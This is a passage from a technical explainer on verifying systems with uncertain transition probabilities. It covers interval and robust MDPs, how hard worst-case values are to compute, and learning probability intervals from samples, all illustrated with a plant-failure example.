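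Zero lower bounds also affect which automata a verifier can use. Translating an LTL formula often produces a nondeterministic automaton, which at some points has to guess how the rest of the run will go. Removing the guesses can make the automaton exponentially larger. In an ordinary MDP, the controller can make the guesses without lowering its probability of success if the automaton belongs to a class called good-for-MDPs. Bahmani and colleagues prove that these automata also suffice for stable interval MDPs. Unstable ones need automata that are good for games, meaning that a player facing an adversary can make every guess correctly from the past alone. They need this stronger condition because nature can respond to a guess by removing the transition that would have made it correct.

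They tested their algorithms on models of a drone and a space shuttle with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions, after checking that every model was stable. They argue that models learned from data are naturally stable because every observed transition gets a positive probability. But this argument assumes that transitions missing from the data are impossible. If a plant's logs contain no fires, a cautious interval for the probability of fire runs from zero to a positive upper bound, which makes the model unstable.

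### What PRISM and Storm support

PRISM and Storm are programs that check probabilistic models against formal specifications. According to PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, part of its manual, a modeller enters an interval MDP by writing intervals where the probabilities would normally go. With states 0 to 3 for Normal, Degraded, Safe shutdown and Failed, the line for Normal is

`[] s=0 -> [0.80,0.95]:(s'=2) + [0.04,0.15]:(s'=1) + [0.01,0.05]:(s'=3);`

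A query then specifies min or max twice, first for the policy and then for nature. `Pminmax=? [ F "failed" ]`, where F means "eventually", gives the plant's 6.2%, and `Pminmin` gives the optimistic 1.04%. PRISM accepts LTL formulas in such queries. It also computes the expected reward accumulated until a run reaches a target or satisfies an LTL formula of the kind that a finite run can show to be true.

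Suilen and colleagues' November 2024 survey described general-purpose tools for robust MDPs as still limited. PRISM and Storm both offered basic checking of interval MDPs, with PRISM slightly ahead, and a newer package, IntervalMDP.jl, did the same in Julia. The survey lists support for L1 balls among the extensions still needed.

Storm was stronger on parametric MDPs, in which transition probabilities are formulas that can share unknown parameters, so a single parameter can represent a common cause behind several transitions. However, the usual question for such models is whether some parameter value makes every policy satisfy the specification, whereas a safety guarantee needs one policy that satisfies it for every parameter value.

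PRISM's intervals cannot express shared causes in this way. When two components of a model move at the same time, PRISM multiplies their intervals and treats the resulting intervals as independent of one another. Suppose two pumps each fail with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The interval is 0.01 to 0.09 for both failing, 0.07 to 0.27 for only one particular pump failing, and 0.49 to 0.81 for neither failing. These intervals allow both pumps to fail with probability 0.09 while each pump has a total failure probability of 0.16. Two independent pumps with that failure probability would both fail with probability 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.026.

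## When unknown probabilities depend on one another

The robust Bellman equation lets nature pick the worst distribution for each state and action separately, so it can combine values that never occur together. Suppose that one unknown number t, somewhere between 0 and 1, sets three of the plant's probabilities:

- Normal to Failed: 0.01 + 0.04t
- Normal to Degraded: 0.04 + 0.11t
- Degraded to Failed, after a stop: 0.08 − 0.04t

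Each formula covers exactly the engineers' range for that transition. The number t could stand for hidden wear, if worn plants break down more often but their crews have had more practice at stopping them safely. If the controller always stops in Degraded, the total probability of failure is

0.01 + 0.04t + (0.04 + 0.11t)(0.08 − 0.04t) = 0.0132 + 0.0472t − 0.0044t²

This rises with t and reaches 0.056 at t = 1, so the worst case is 5.6% and the plant meets the 6% limit. Treating the intervals as independent gave a worst case of 6.2%, which is over the limit, because it combined t = 1 in Normal with t = 0 in Degraded, and no single plant has both values.

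The improvement comes from stops being safer in worn plants. The link between the two probabilities of leaving Normal doesn't contribute, since both are highest when t = 1. The plant would still pass if the effect were weaker, as long as stops fail at most 6.6% of the time when t = 1. But if the engineers are wrong about the crews, and stops are no safer in worn plants, the true probability of failure could be as high as 6.2%, above the proved bound. Wrongly assuming independence is safer than wrongly assuming a link, because the independent set contains every linked combination.

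### Rectangular and non-rectangular sets

An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair, so the probabilities at one pair never restrict those at another. It is s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked, but those at different states may not. Any other set is non-rectangular.

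Suilen and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a small model that has three unknown probabilities. Two of them, u and v, belong to actions a and b in the same state, and the third, w, belongs to an action in another state.

| Set | u | v | w | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 𝒰₁ | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | (s,a)-rectangular |
| 𝒰₂ | 0.1 to 0.4 | 2u | 0.1 to 0.9 | s-rectangular |
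| 𝒰₃ | 0.1 to 0.4 | 2u | u | Non-rectangular |

The plant with independent intervals is (s,a)-rectangular. It would still be (s,a)-rectangular if wear linked only the two probabilities out of Normal, because both belong to one distribution. The link between Normal and Degraded makes the set non-rectangular, so working backwards one state at a time no longer gives the exact worst case. This method still gives a valid bound, because it is equivalent to enlarging the set until it is rectangular.

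### What nature sees before it chooses

When a set links two actions in the same state, the worst case depends on whether nature sees the controller's action before choosing the probabilities. Suilen and colleagues give an example with an unknown probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. The rewards they report imply an expected reward of 100 − 50p for action a and 50 + 50p for action b.

If nature sees the action, it sets p to 0.9 after a and to 0.1 after b, and the controller's expected reward is 55 either way. The link between the actions then has no effect, because nature can choose p to suit the action it has seen. If nature must choose first, the controller can toss a fair coin between the actions, and its expected reward is 75 whatever p is. Letting nature see the action lowers the guaranteed reward from 75 to 55. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues,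 2024) gives a similar example in which the reward falls from 150 to 30.

The controller needs the coin to guarantee 75. If it always takes a, it is guaranteed only 55 under either rule, since the worst p for that policy is 0.9. The guarantee of 75 holds if p is a fact about the world that does not respond to the coin. If an attacker can watch the controller and then interfere, only 55 is guaranteed.

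### Whether nature can change its choice

Under static uncertainty, nature must make the same choice every time the system returns to a state and action, while under dynamic uncertainty it can choose again at each step. This distinction matters for the plant with hidden wear even though the plant never revisits a state. If t could change between Normal and Degraded, nature would use t = 1 and then t = 0, and the worst case would go back to 6.2%. The 5.6% bound requires t to stay the same for the whole run, which is plausible for wear but not for weather.

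Iyengar proved that the two rules agree for an (s,a)-rectangular set if the controller always treats a given state in the same way. Fixing such a policy leaves a model without actions, and *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Krak, T'Joens and De Bock, 2019) proves a matching result for models of this kind. If each state has its own closed, convex set of next-state distributions, both rules give the same highest and lowest probabilities of ever reaching a bad state, and the same highest and lowest expected times to reach it.

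The agreement can fail for questions about a particular time. In *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains*, T'Joens and De Bock (2021) describe a two-state system, which we can think of as a machine that is either running or paused. After a pause, it always runs for at least one step. While running, it pauses at the next step with an unknown probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

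Suppose the machine is paused now. To be paused again exactly three steps later, it must start running, keep running and then pause. If q is fixed, the probability of this is (1 − q)q, which is at most 0.25. If q can change, it can be 0 and then 1, which makes the machine certain to be paused at that step. Under either rule, though, the highest long-run share of time spent paused is one half, because every pause is followed by a step of running.

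The choice between the static and dynamic rules can affect whether a model meets a limit on failures within a fixed number of steps, so a specification that sets such a limit should state which rule applies. Suilen and colleagues describe the choice as a concern only in models with loops and an infinite horizon, but the question about the machine, which has a loop, covers only three steps.

### Lists of candidate worlds

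Sometimes the modeller can list a few complete candidates for the true world. A multi-environment MDP represents them as a finite set of MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition functions. One of these MDPs is the true one throughout, but the controller does not know which. Such models are usually non-rectangular, because learning one transition probability can reveal others.

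An earlier example had two models of a plant. In world 1, stopping fails 3% of the time and repairing fails 9% of the time, and in world 2 these figures are reversed. Suppose a warning light now comes on before the plant reaches Degraded. The light is green with probability 0.9 in world 1 and 0.1 in world 2, and otherwise red. The lowest failure probability the controller can guarantee depends on what nature is allowed to do.

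| What nature may do | Best policy | Guaranteed failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a world in Degraded after seeing the action | Any | 9% |
| Pick a world again in Degraded without seeing the action | Toss a fair coin | 6% |
| Keep one world throughout | Stop after green, repair after red | 3.6% |

The last policy needs memory because the plant is in the same state, Degraded, whichever light came on. In each world the light indicates the better action 90% of the time, so the failure probability is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.036. If the controller could take three independent readings and follow the majority, this probability would fall to about 3.2%. More readings would bring it closer to 3%, but the controller would have to keep count of them.

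*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) shows that, even with only two environments, a policy with unlimited memory can do better in both than any policy with finite memory. It also gives a case where a randomised policy does better in both than any policy that never randomises. Randomness helps because a fixed choice may be wrong in some environment, and the controller may have no evidence about which environment it is in.

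In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) find that considering policies without randomness is enough to decide whether some policy succeeds with probability 1 in every environment, but that randomness is needed in general when the best guarantee is below 1. According to *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023), even the smallest policy that reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments.

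### Shared parameters

The plant with hidden wear is a parametric MDP with shared parameter t, so it describes infinitely many candidate worlds, one for each value of t. For a fixed policy, one can sometimes write the failure probability as a formula in t, as above, and then find its maximum.

Checking a few values of the parameter is not always enough. Suppose that a plant degrades with probability t and, once degraded, fails with probability 1 − t. It can't fail if t is 0 or 1, but it fails 25% of the time if t is 0.5. An analysis using a multi-environment MDP with only the two extreme values would wrongly conclude that the plant never fails.

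The modeller also has to decide whether the controller will know the parameter before acting. Suilen and colleagues use the example of a drone whose chance of crashing depends on the weather. If the operator can observe the day's weather first, a good policy for each kind of weather is enough. Otherwise, one policy has to work in all kinds of weather. In the example with the warning light, a controller that knew the true world would fail 3% of the time, compared with 3.6% for one that had to rely on the light.

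### When the controller cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the controller receives observations instead of the state itself. A drone, for example, may have only an estimate of its position. One can turn a multi-environment MDP into a POMDP by copying the state space for each environment and hiding from the controller which copy it is in. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) considers the case where both the state and the environment are hidden, and the controller uses its observations to estimate the state and rule out environments.

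A robust POMDP adds an uncertainty set to a POMDP. Bovy and colleagues show that the static and dynamic rules can give different values even if the set is (s,a)-rectangular. They place the two rules at the ends of a scale called stickiness, which specifies when nature's choices become permanent. A drone with a dented blade drifts with an unknown but fixed probability, so nature's choice is permanent from the start. Wind changes during the flight, so that choice never becomes permanent. The chance of detection is in between if a town is still deciding where to put monitors in its no-fly zones, because that chance becomes fixed only once the monitors are in place.

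In one of their examples, the controller can guarantee a reward of 66⅔ if nature's choices stick from the start, but only 65½ if they never stick. The gap arises because the controller cannot see the state, so it has to remember past observations and act on them. Nature can exploit this by adapting its choices to what has happened so far. With this kind of set, a controller that could see the state would not need memory.

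This gap is small, but Bovy and colleagues constructed the example to prove that a gap can exist, so it does not show how large the effect usually is. The effect matters in practice because published algorithms for robust POMDPs assume different rules, often without stating them. Two algorithms could therefore report different guarantees for the same uncertainty set without either being wrong. Bovy and colleagues prove that an optimal policy always exists when the rules are explicit and the number of steps is finite. They leave open whether one always exists for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

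### Independence in imprecise Markov chains

Researchers in imprecise probability have studied the same choices in models without actions. An imprecise Markov chain has a set of possible next-state distributions for each state. T'Joens and De Bock distinguish three assumptions about how the true process may draw on these sets.

| Assumption | Processes allowed |
|---|---|
| Repetition independence | Each state keeps one distribution forever |
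| Complete independence | The distributions may change over time, but not in response to earlier states |
| Epistemic irrelevance | The next distribution may depend on the whole history |

Repetition independence corresponds to static uncertainty. Each assumption allows every process that the one above it allows, so the bounds stay the same or widen as you move down the table. Strong independence, a common term in this literature, allows the processes that complete independence allows, plus all their mixtures. T'Joens and De Bock doubt that the mixtures have a sensible meaning, but adding them does not change the bounds. In *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, Škulj (2025) uses "strong independence" for the processes without the mixtures.

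Strong independence and epistemic irrelevance often give the same probability bounds for future events but different bounds for past ones. Suppose a pump is either on or off in each hour. It is on in the first hour with probability exactly 0.5, and in each later hour with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever its state in the hour before. If an engineer sees it on in the first hour, the upper probability that it is on in the third is 0.6 under both assumptions.

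Now suppose the engineer sees the pump only in the third hour, finds it on, and asks whether it was on in the first. The upper probability that it was is 0.6 under epistemic irrelevance but 0.52 under strong independence. The first is higher because epistemic irrelevance allows the pump's state in the third hour to depend directly on its state in the first, while strong independence allows only a weaker connection through the second hour.

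*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) states that, in an imprecise Markov chain, epistemic irrelevance and strong independence give the same answer if the evidence comes before the state in question, but can give different answers if it comes after. Bounds computed under epistemic irrelevance always contain those computed under strong independence, so they are a safe substitute. However, the numerical comparisons in *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (2010) showed differences large enough that the substitute could be quite crude.

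An engineer investigating an incident therefore has to decide whether the system could have a hidden memory. The decision makes no difference for the probability of ever reaching a bad state, because the result of Krak and colleagues also covers epistemic irrelevance. If the plant's controller always stops in Degraded, the 6.2% bound from the independent intervals holds even if the plant's behaviour depends on its whole history, as long as every next-state probability stays within the engineers' ranges. The 5.6% bound is not guaranteed to hold in that case, because it depends on t staying the same from Normal to Degraded.

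## How hard worst-case values are to compute

The greedy algorithm finds the worst-case transition probabilities at one state by sorting a list. The time needed to solve a whole model depends on the shape of the uncertainty set, the discount factor and what the controller can observe.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the length of the input in bits. It is strongly polynomial if, in addition, its number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the number of states, actions and other input numbers, however many digits those numbers have. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

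### Convexity and rectangularity

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) worked out how the uncertainty set affects the difficulty of evaluating a given policy and the kind of policy the controller needs. Suilen and colleagues summarise the results for discounted rewards when nature must keep one transition function throughout.

| Uncertainty set | Policy that suffices | Evaluating a policy |
|---|---|---|
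| Convex, (s,a)-rectangular | No memory, no randomness | Polynomial |
| Convex, s-rectangular | No memory, may randomise | Polynomial |
| Convex, non-rectangular | Memory and randomness | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, (s,a)-rectangular | No memory, no randomness | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, s-rectangular | Memory and randomness | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, non-rectangular | Memory and randomness | NP-hard |

NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs of each type. If a nonconvex set is a short list of complete models, one can evaluate a memoryless policy in each model and take the worst result. The difficulty comes from sets described indirectly through constraints, such as a requirement that each of 100 unknowns be either 0 or 1.

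### Why coupling makes evaluation hard

*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the hardness proof for convex, non-rectangular sets relies on integer feasibility, the problem of deciding whether a system of linear constraints has a solution in whole numbers.

A small model gives the idea. Suppose each run of a plant tests one of three valves, chosen at random, first under pressure and then under vacuum. Valve i passes the first test with unknown probability xᵢ and the second with probability 1 − xᵢ, because a seal that suits one test suits the other less. The run fails unless the valve passes both tests, so the probability of failure is

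1 − (1/3) Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

This equals 1 only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1. If the engineers know that x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₂ + x₃ = 1, the values 1, 0 and 1 are possible, and they make failure certain. If the engineers also know that x₁ + x₃ = 1, the only solution is one half for all three, and the probability of failure is 0.75. Deciding whether the worst case is 1 is therefore the same as deciding whether the constraints have a solution in zeros and ones. Equations as simple as these are easy to check for any number of valves, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for linear constraints in general.

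Even approximating these worst cases is hard. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that, unless P = NP, no method can do so in time polynomial in both the input size and the number of digits of accuracy.

Researchers have looked for easier kinds of coupling. One proposal, r-rectangularity, builds every transition distribution from r shared factors, and the original papers claimed that this made evaluation tractable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* proves that evaluation is NP-hard in general even when r = 1. It also identifies a case in which adding states turns an r-rectangular set into an (s,a)-rectangular one. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the general hardness result does not apply to certain coupled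 sets bounded by an Lp norm, and offers what it calls the first efficient method for evaluating policies against them.

Finding a good policy can be hard even where evaluating one is easy. In the problem studied in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), choosing the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, whether or not the policy can be randomised, and methods that improve a randomised policy in small steps can get stuck at a local optimum. Coupling only the costs can also make the problem hard. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the set of transition functions is finite and (s,a)-rectangular but the set of possible cost functions is finite and non-rectangular.

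### Exact values for L∞ sets

For (s,a)-rectangular sets with discounted rewards, value iteration can approximate the robust value to any desired accuracy. Computing the value exactly is harder, and until 2026 nobody had proved that it takes polynomial time, even when the sets are L∞ balls. An L∞ ball contains every distribution in which each probability is within δ of its estimate, so it restricts each probability to an interval of half-width δ, cut off at 0 and 1.

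In January 2026, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for these sets if the discount factor γ is fixed. They first fix the controller's policy and run policy iteration on nature's choices alone. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ. That alone does not bound the number of rounds by a polynomial, because nature may have exponentially many corners to try.

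The proof tracks how much probability nature still has to move from one next state to another to match its optimal choice. Weighted by the difference in value between the two next states, the largest such amount determines the total error to within a factor that depends only on γ and the number of states n. Since the total error keeps shrinking, the amount of probability behind the largest term must at least halve within

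L = log((1 − γ)/(2n²)) / log γ

rounds. The halving has to end, because each amount is a combination of the estimates and radii with small whole-number coefficients, and combinations of this kind take only about n log n different orders of magnitude in binary. There are at most n³ combinations of a state and two next states, so the number of rounds is at most of order n⁴ log n × L.

A similar argument applies to the controller's choices. About every log(1 − γ)/log γ rounds, the algorithm permanently drops at least one action at one state, and a model with n states and m actions has only nm state-action pairs to drop.

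### The discount factor and stochastic games

These bounds grow quickly as γ approaches 1. For 100 states, L is about 116 rounds when γ = 0.9, about 1,440 when γ = 0.99 and about 16,800 when γ = 0.999. Each extra 9 in γ adds one digit to the input but multiplies L by more than ten, so the bound is not polynomial if γ is part of the input.

Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time for any discount factor. Robust MDPs are harder because they include turn-based stochastic games, in which two opponents take turns moving on a graph and chance decides some of the moves. Such a game can be written as an L∞ robust MDP in which nature has a radius of 1 wherever the second player moves, so that nature can pick any next state.

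The known method for converting in the other direction can require exponentially many moves, because it gives the second player one move for every corner of every uncertainty set, and an L∞ ball can have exponentially many corners. Asadi and colleagues say that a 2021 paper overlooked this when it claimed a polynomial bound for L∞ sets based on a 2013 result about stochastic games.

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm for every discount factor would also solve parity games in polynomial time. Parity games are two-player games on graphs, and whether they can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

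This matters for safety because a failure probability is not discounted. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts 37% as much as an immediate one, so a discounted value understates late failures.

### Linear programming for other convex sets

The plant's intervals have unequal widths, so the January theorem does not cover them. Pérez, writing in April, allows any (s,a)-rectangular set defined by a list of linear inequalities. This includes the plant's intervals and the straight line that represented a common cause of degradation and failure.

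For a fixed policy and discounted rewards, the worst-case values are the largest numbers V(s) that satisfy

V(s) ≤ R(s) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′)

for every state s and every allowed distribution p. There are usually infinitely many such distributions, and hence infinitely many constraints. But nature's problem at each state is itself a linear program, and the theory of duality lets one replace all the constraints for that state with a few new ones, at the cost of one extra variable for each inequality that describes the set. The result is a single linear program of polynomial size.

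Since a memoryless deterministic policy is enough here, one can guess a policy and check it in polynomial time, so deciding whether some policy meets a given threshold is in NP. Policy iteration also takes polynomial time at a fixed discount factor, but it is not known to take strongly polynomial time, because no strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming is known. For s-rectangular sets, Pérez proves only that the threshold problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory but possibly exponential time.

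The result for evaluating a policy extends to failure probabilities if all transition functions in the set allow the same transitions, as they do for the plant. A verifier given a memoryless policy can therefore compute its worst-case failure probability in polynomial time. Whether the result still holds when nature can remove transitions is an open question.

The same paper connects robust MDPs to bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states of an ordinary MDP behave. Pérez builds a robust MDP whose states are pairs of the original states. The agent takes the same action in both states of a pair, and the reward is the difference between their rewards, scaled by 1 − γ. Nature chooses how to correlate their random transitions and minimizes the total reward by matching similar outcomes as far as the two distributions allow. The robust value of the pair equals the distance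 between the two states. If they have the same rewards and transition probabilities, nature can always move both to the same next state, and the distance is zero.

### L1 sets and other Lp sets

In May 2026, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues extended the January result to L1 balls in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*, again for a fixed discount factor. They sort the next states from worst to best and compare running totals of probability, instead of comparing pairs of next states. This also improves the bound on evaluating a policy for L∞ sets by a factor of n.

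For Lp balls with p a whole number greater than 1, the exact worst case can involve roots. Suppose the engineers replace the ranges for the plant's Normal state with an L2 ball of radius 0.03, which limits the square root of the sum of squared errors. If the controller stops in Degraded, the next states have values 0, 0.08 and 1, whose squared distances from their average of 0.36 add up to 0.6176. The worst-case probability of failure is

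0.0264 + 0.03 × √0.6176 ≈ 0.050

where 0.0264 is the value at the estimates for Normal. A larger model can add up many such roots, and someone then has to decide whether the total exceeds a limit. Asadi and colleagues prove that the threshold problem for Lp balls is at least as hard as comparing a sum of p-th roots with a whole number. For square roots, this problem has been open since 1976, and nobody has proved even that it is in NP.

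This is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, and it applies to computing exact answers. A verifier who can tolerate a small error in the worst-case value can still use value iteration.

### How many rounds policy iteration needs

The May paper also tested policy iteration on models with up to 256 states, using exact fractions. On four standard benchmarks (grid navigation, inventory management, machine replacement and random MDPs), the number of rounds stayed in the low double digits. On a chain that Asadi and colleagues designed to be difficult, it grew in proportion to the number of states. All counts were several orders of magnitude below the proved bounds. The main results used a discount factor of γ = 0.5, which makes convergence easy, but other values gave similar trends.

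Pérez compared value iteration and policy iteration on bisimulation distances for a grid game, with γ = 0.9. The policy iteration figures are averages over ten random starting policies.

| States | Value iteration | Policy iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 143 rounds, 333 seconds | 5.8 rounds, 12 seconds |
| 10,000 | 143 rounds, 5,298 seconds | 6.9 rounds, 314 seconds |
| 160,000 | Unfinished after two hours | Out of memory |

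Policy iteration needs few rounds, but each requires solving a large linear program that covers every state. For the largest model, the first of these programs exhausted the computer's 32 GB of memory. Value iteration solves many small programs instead, which takes less memory but more time.

### Shared parameters, hidden states and credal networks

Parameter synthesis is the problem of deciding whether a model can meet a specification for some values of its unknown parameters. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that several versions are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The polynomial problem is NP-hard and lies in PSPACE. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the same result even for Markov chains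 without loops.

Verifying a fixed policy requires a similar search, because the guarantee fails if any parameter value raises the probability of failure above the limit. The difficulty depends heavily on the number of parameters. For Markov chains, the problem is solvable in polynomial time if that number is fixed, according to *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019). The plant with hidden wear has only one parameter, so its coupling does not make it hard to check.

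In a multi-environment MDP, it is easy to check a memoryless policy against a list of environments, but finding a policy that works in all of them is hard. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With only two environments, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The controller may have to remember which environments are still consistent with its observations, and 20 environments have more than a million non-empty subsets.

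Computing optimal policies for POMDPs over an infinite horizon is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it correctly for every model. Robust POMDPs include ordinary POMDPs as a special case, so the same limit applies to them. A verifier can avoid this limit by restricting the controller to a fixed amount of memory, but the best such policy may be worse than one with more memory.

Credal networks involve no actions but raise similar problems. They are graphs in which each variable has a credal set for each combination of its parents' values. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* proves that computing bounds under strong independence is NP-hard even when the graph is a tree and all but one of the variables have only two values. Under epistemic irrelevance, computing bounds for trees takes polynomial time, but this is unlikely to extend to more general graphs. An analyst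 can therefore sometimes get an answer faster by accepting the wider bounds that epistemic irrelevance gives.

### Counting states

The bounds for robust MDPs are polynomial in the number of states, but engineers usually describe a system by its variables. A plant with 18 components, each either working or broken, has 262,144 states, more than the model that exhausted the memory in Pérez's experiment. Each additional component doubles the number of states n, so an algorithm whose running time grows as n³ takes eight times as long. Storing one eight-byte value per state takes 8.6 gigabytes for 30 components and 8.8 terabytes for 40, before counting any transitions. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore be unusable on a plant with only 40 components, unless someone finds a smaller model that still gives a valid bound.

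## Learning probability intervals from samples

So far, the plant's ranges have come from the engineers' judgment. With enough recorded runs, the engineers could compute the ranges from data and state how often the method gives ranges that contain the true probabilities. Computer scientists call this statistical model checking because it checks a formal specification by sampling the system's behaviour.

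### From samples to a bound on failure

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the usual procedure for an MDP with unknown probabilities:

1. Sample: run the system and count how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
2. Infer: turn the counts into a confidence interval for every transition probability.
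3. Solve: compute the optimistic and robust values of the resulting interval MDP.
4. If these two values are more than ε apart, return to the first step.

The aim is a PAC guarantee, meaning a value within ε of the true one with at least a stated confidence.

The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If an outcome has a certain frequency in n independent samples, its true probability is within

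√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of that frequency, except with probability at most δ. The plant has seven unknown transition probabilities: three out of Normal and two after each action in Degraded. Suppose the engineers accept a total error probability of 0.01. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the chances for each, even if the errors are related. Giving each transition δ = 0.01/7 therefore keeps the total within 0.01. A half-width of 0.02 then requires

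n = log(1,400) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 9,060

samples for each state and action.

If the observed frequencies match the original estimates, the interval for direct failure is now 0 to 0.04, for failure after a stop 0.04 to 0.08, and for failure after a repair 0.03 to 0.07. The greedy algorithm selects repair and gives a worst case of 0.04 + 0.08 × 0.07 = 0.0456, which is within the 6% limit. At least 99% of the time, this procedure yields seven correct intervals, so the true transition function is in the uncertainty set and the bound holds for the true plant. The chance that the model is wrong, at most 1%, applies once to the whole model rather than to each step, so it does not grow with the length of a run. The 99% guarantee covers all policies at once, so the engineers can choose a policy after seeing the data.

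The number of transitions has little effect on the samples needed per action. Increasing it from seven to a million raises the requirement for each state and action only 2.6 times, to about 23,900 samples. The interval's width has a larger effect, since halving the half-width requires four times as many samples.

Sampling can take even more runs when runs rarely reach the relevant states. If every run has to start in Normal, only 8% reach Degraded, so collecting 9,060 samples for each of the two actions there takes about 226,000 runs.

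If the policy is fixed in advance, the engineers can estimate the overall failure probability without a model by running the plant under that policy and counting failures. About 6,600 runs give an estimate within 0.02 of the true probability with 99% confidence. Simulation works less well when they still have to find a policy. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that simulating a selection of policies bounds the best achievable value from one side only, because an untried policy might do better.

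### Tighter intervals

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same width whatever the observed frequency, although rare outcomes vary much less from sample to sample than common ones. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. If an outcome occurs k times in n samples, the upper end of the interval is the probability u for which

P(k or fewer occurrences in n samples, given u) = δ/2

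and the lower end is the probability for which k or more occurrences has probability δ/2. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this interval is never wider than Hoeffding's for the same data.

For the plant, with 181 direct failures in 9,060 samples, Hoeffding gives an interval of 0 to 4% and Clopper-Pearson gives about 1.6% to 2.5%. Using Clopper-Pearson throughout lowers the plant's worst case from 4.6% to about 3%. The intervals do not settle which action is better in Degraded, because those for failure after a stop (5.2% to 6.8%) and after a repair (4.3% to 5.8%) overlap.

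Suppose instead that no repair has failed. The upper end u then solves (1 − u)ⁿ = δ/2, and it falls below 6% after 118 successful repairs. The imprecise Dirichlet model needed only 16 or 32, but its interval is not guaranteed to contain the true probability with any particular frequency.

Another option is to bound the error of a whole distribution. A bound that Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published in 2003 gives an L1 ball around the observed frequencies. For an action with m possible next states, the ball contains the true distribution, except with probability at most δ, if its radius is

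√(2 log((2ᵐ − 2)/δ) / n)

The error probability is now split among only three balls, one for each state-action pair. For Normal, 9,060 samples give a radius of 0.041, so nature can move about 0.02 of the probability to Failed. This is almost the same as with the Hoeffding intervals.

The two methods differ more when an action has many possible next states. Suppose there are 20, all equally frequent in the data, and ten of them lead to certain failure. With the same number of samples and an error probability of 0.0033 for the action, each Hoeffding interval has a half-width of 0.023. In the worst case, the probability of every bad state rises by 0.023 and that of every good state falls by the same amount, which takes the failure probability from 50% to 73%. The L1 ball allows at most 0.033 of probability to move from good states to bad ones, so its worst case is 53%. If just one of the 20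 states is bad, however, the intervals give a slightly tighter bound, because they limit the rise in its probability to 0.023.

### Transitions missing from the data

These calculations assume that the engineers know which transitions are possible. Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge.

| Setting | What the modeller knows |
|---|---|
| White box | All transition probabilities |
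| Grey box | Which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities |
| Black box | A number p_min such that every possible transition has at least that probability |

Without any such knowledge, no finite number of samples supports a guarantee over an infinite horizon. Suppose the plant restarts after every run, and 10,000 runs have passed without a fire. Fires may be impossible, or each run may have a one in a million chance of one. The data hardly distinguish these cases, because 10,000 runs without a fire are 99% likely even in the second. But if the plant runs forever, the probability of a fire at some point is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so any estimate based on these runs is far off in at least one of them. More data doesn't help, because for any number of runs there is a probability of fire small enough that it would probably go unnoticed.

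A finite horizon avoids this problem. If 10,000 runs pass without a fire, we can be 99% confident that the chance of a fire is at most 0.046% per run. The chance of at least one fire is then at most 0.46% over the next ten runs, but could be as high as 37% over the next thousand.

The modeller can also identify all the possible next states by knowing p_min, a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If p_min is 0.001, then 4,603 samples of an action will reveal any particular next state with 99% probability. Kueffner and colleagues describe a more economical test, which adds up the lower bounds on the probabilities of the next states seen so far. Once the total reaches 1 − p_min, there can be no other next state. The modeller can allocate half of the allowed error to identifying the next states and the other half to estimating their probabilities.

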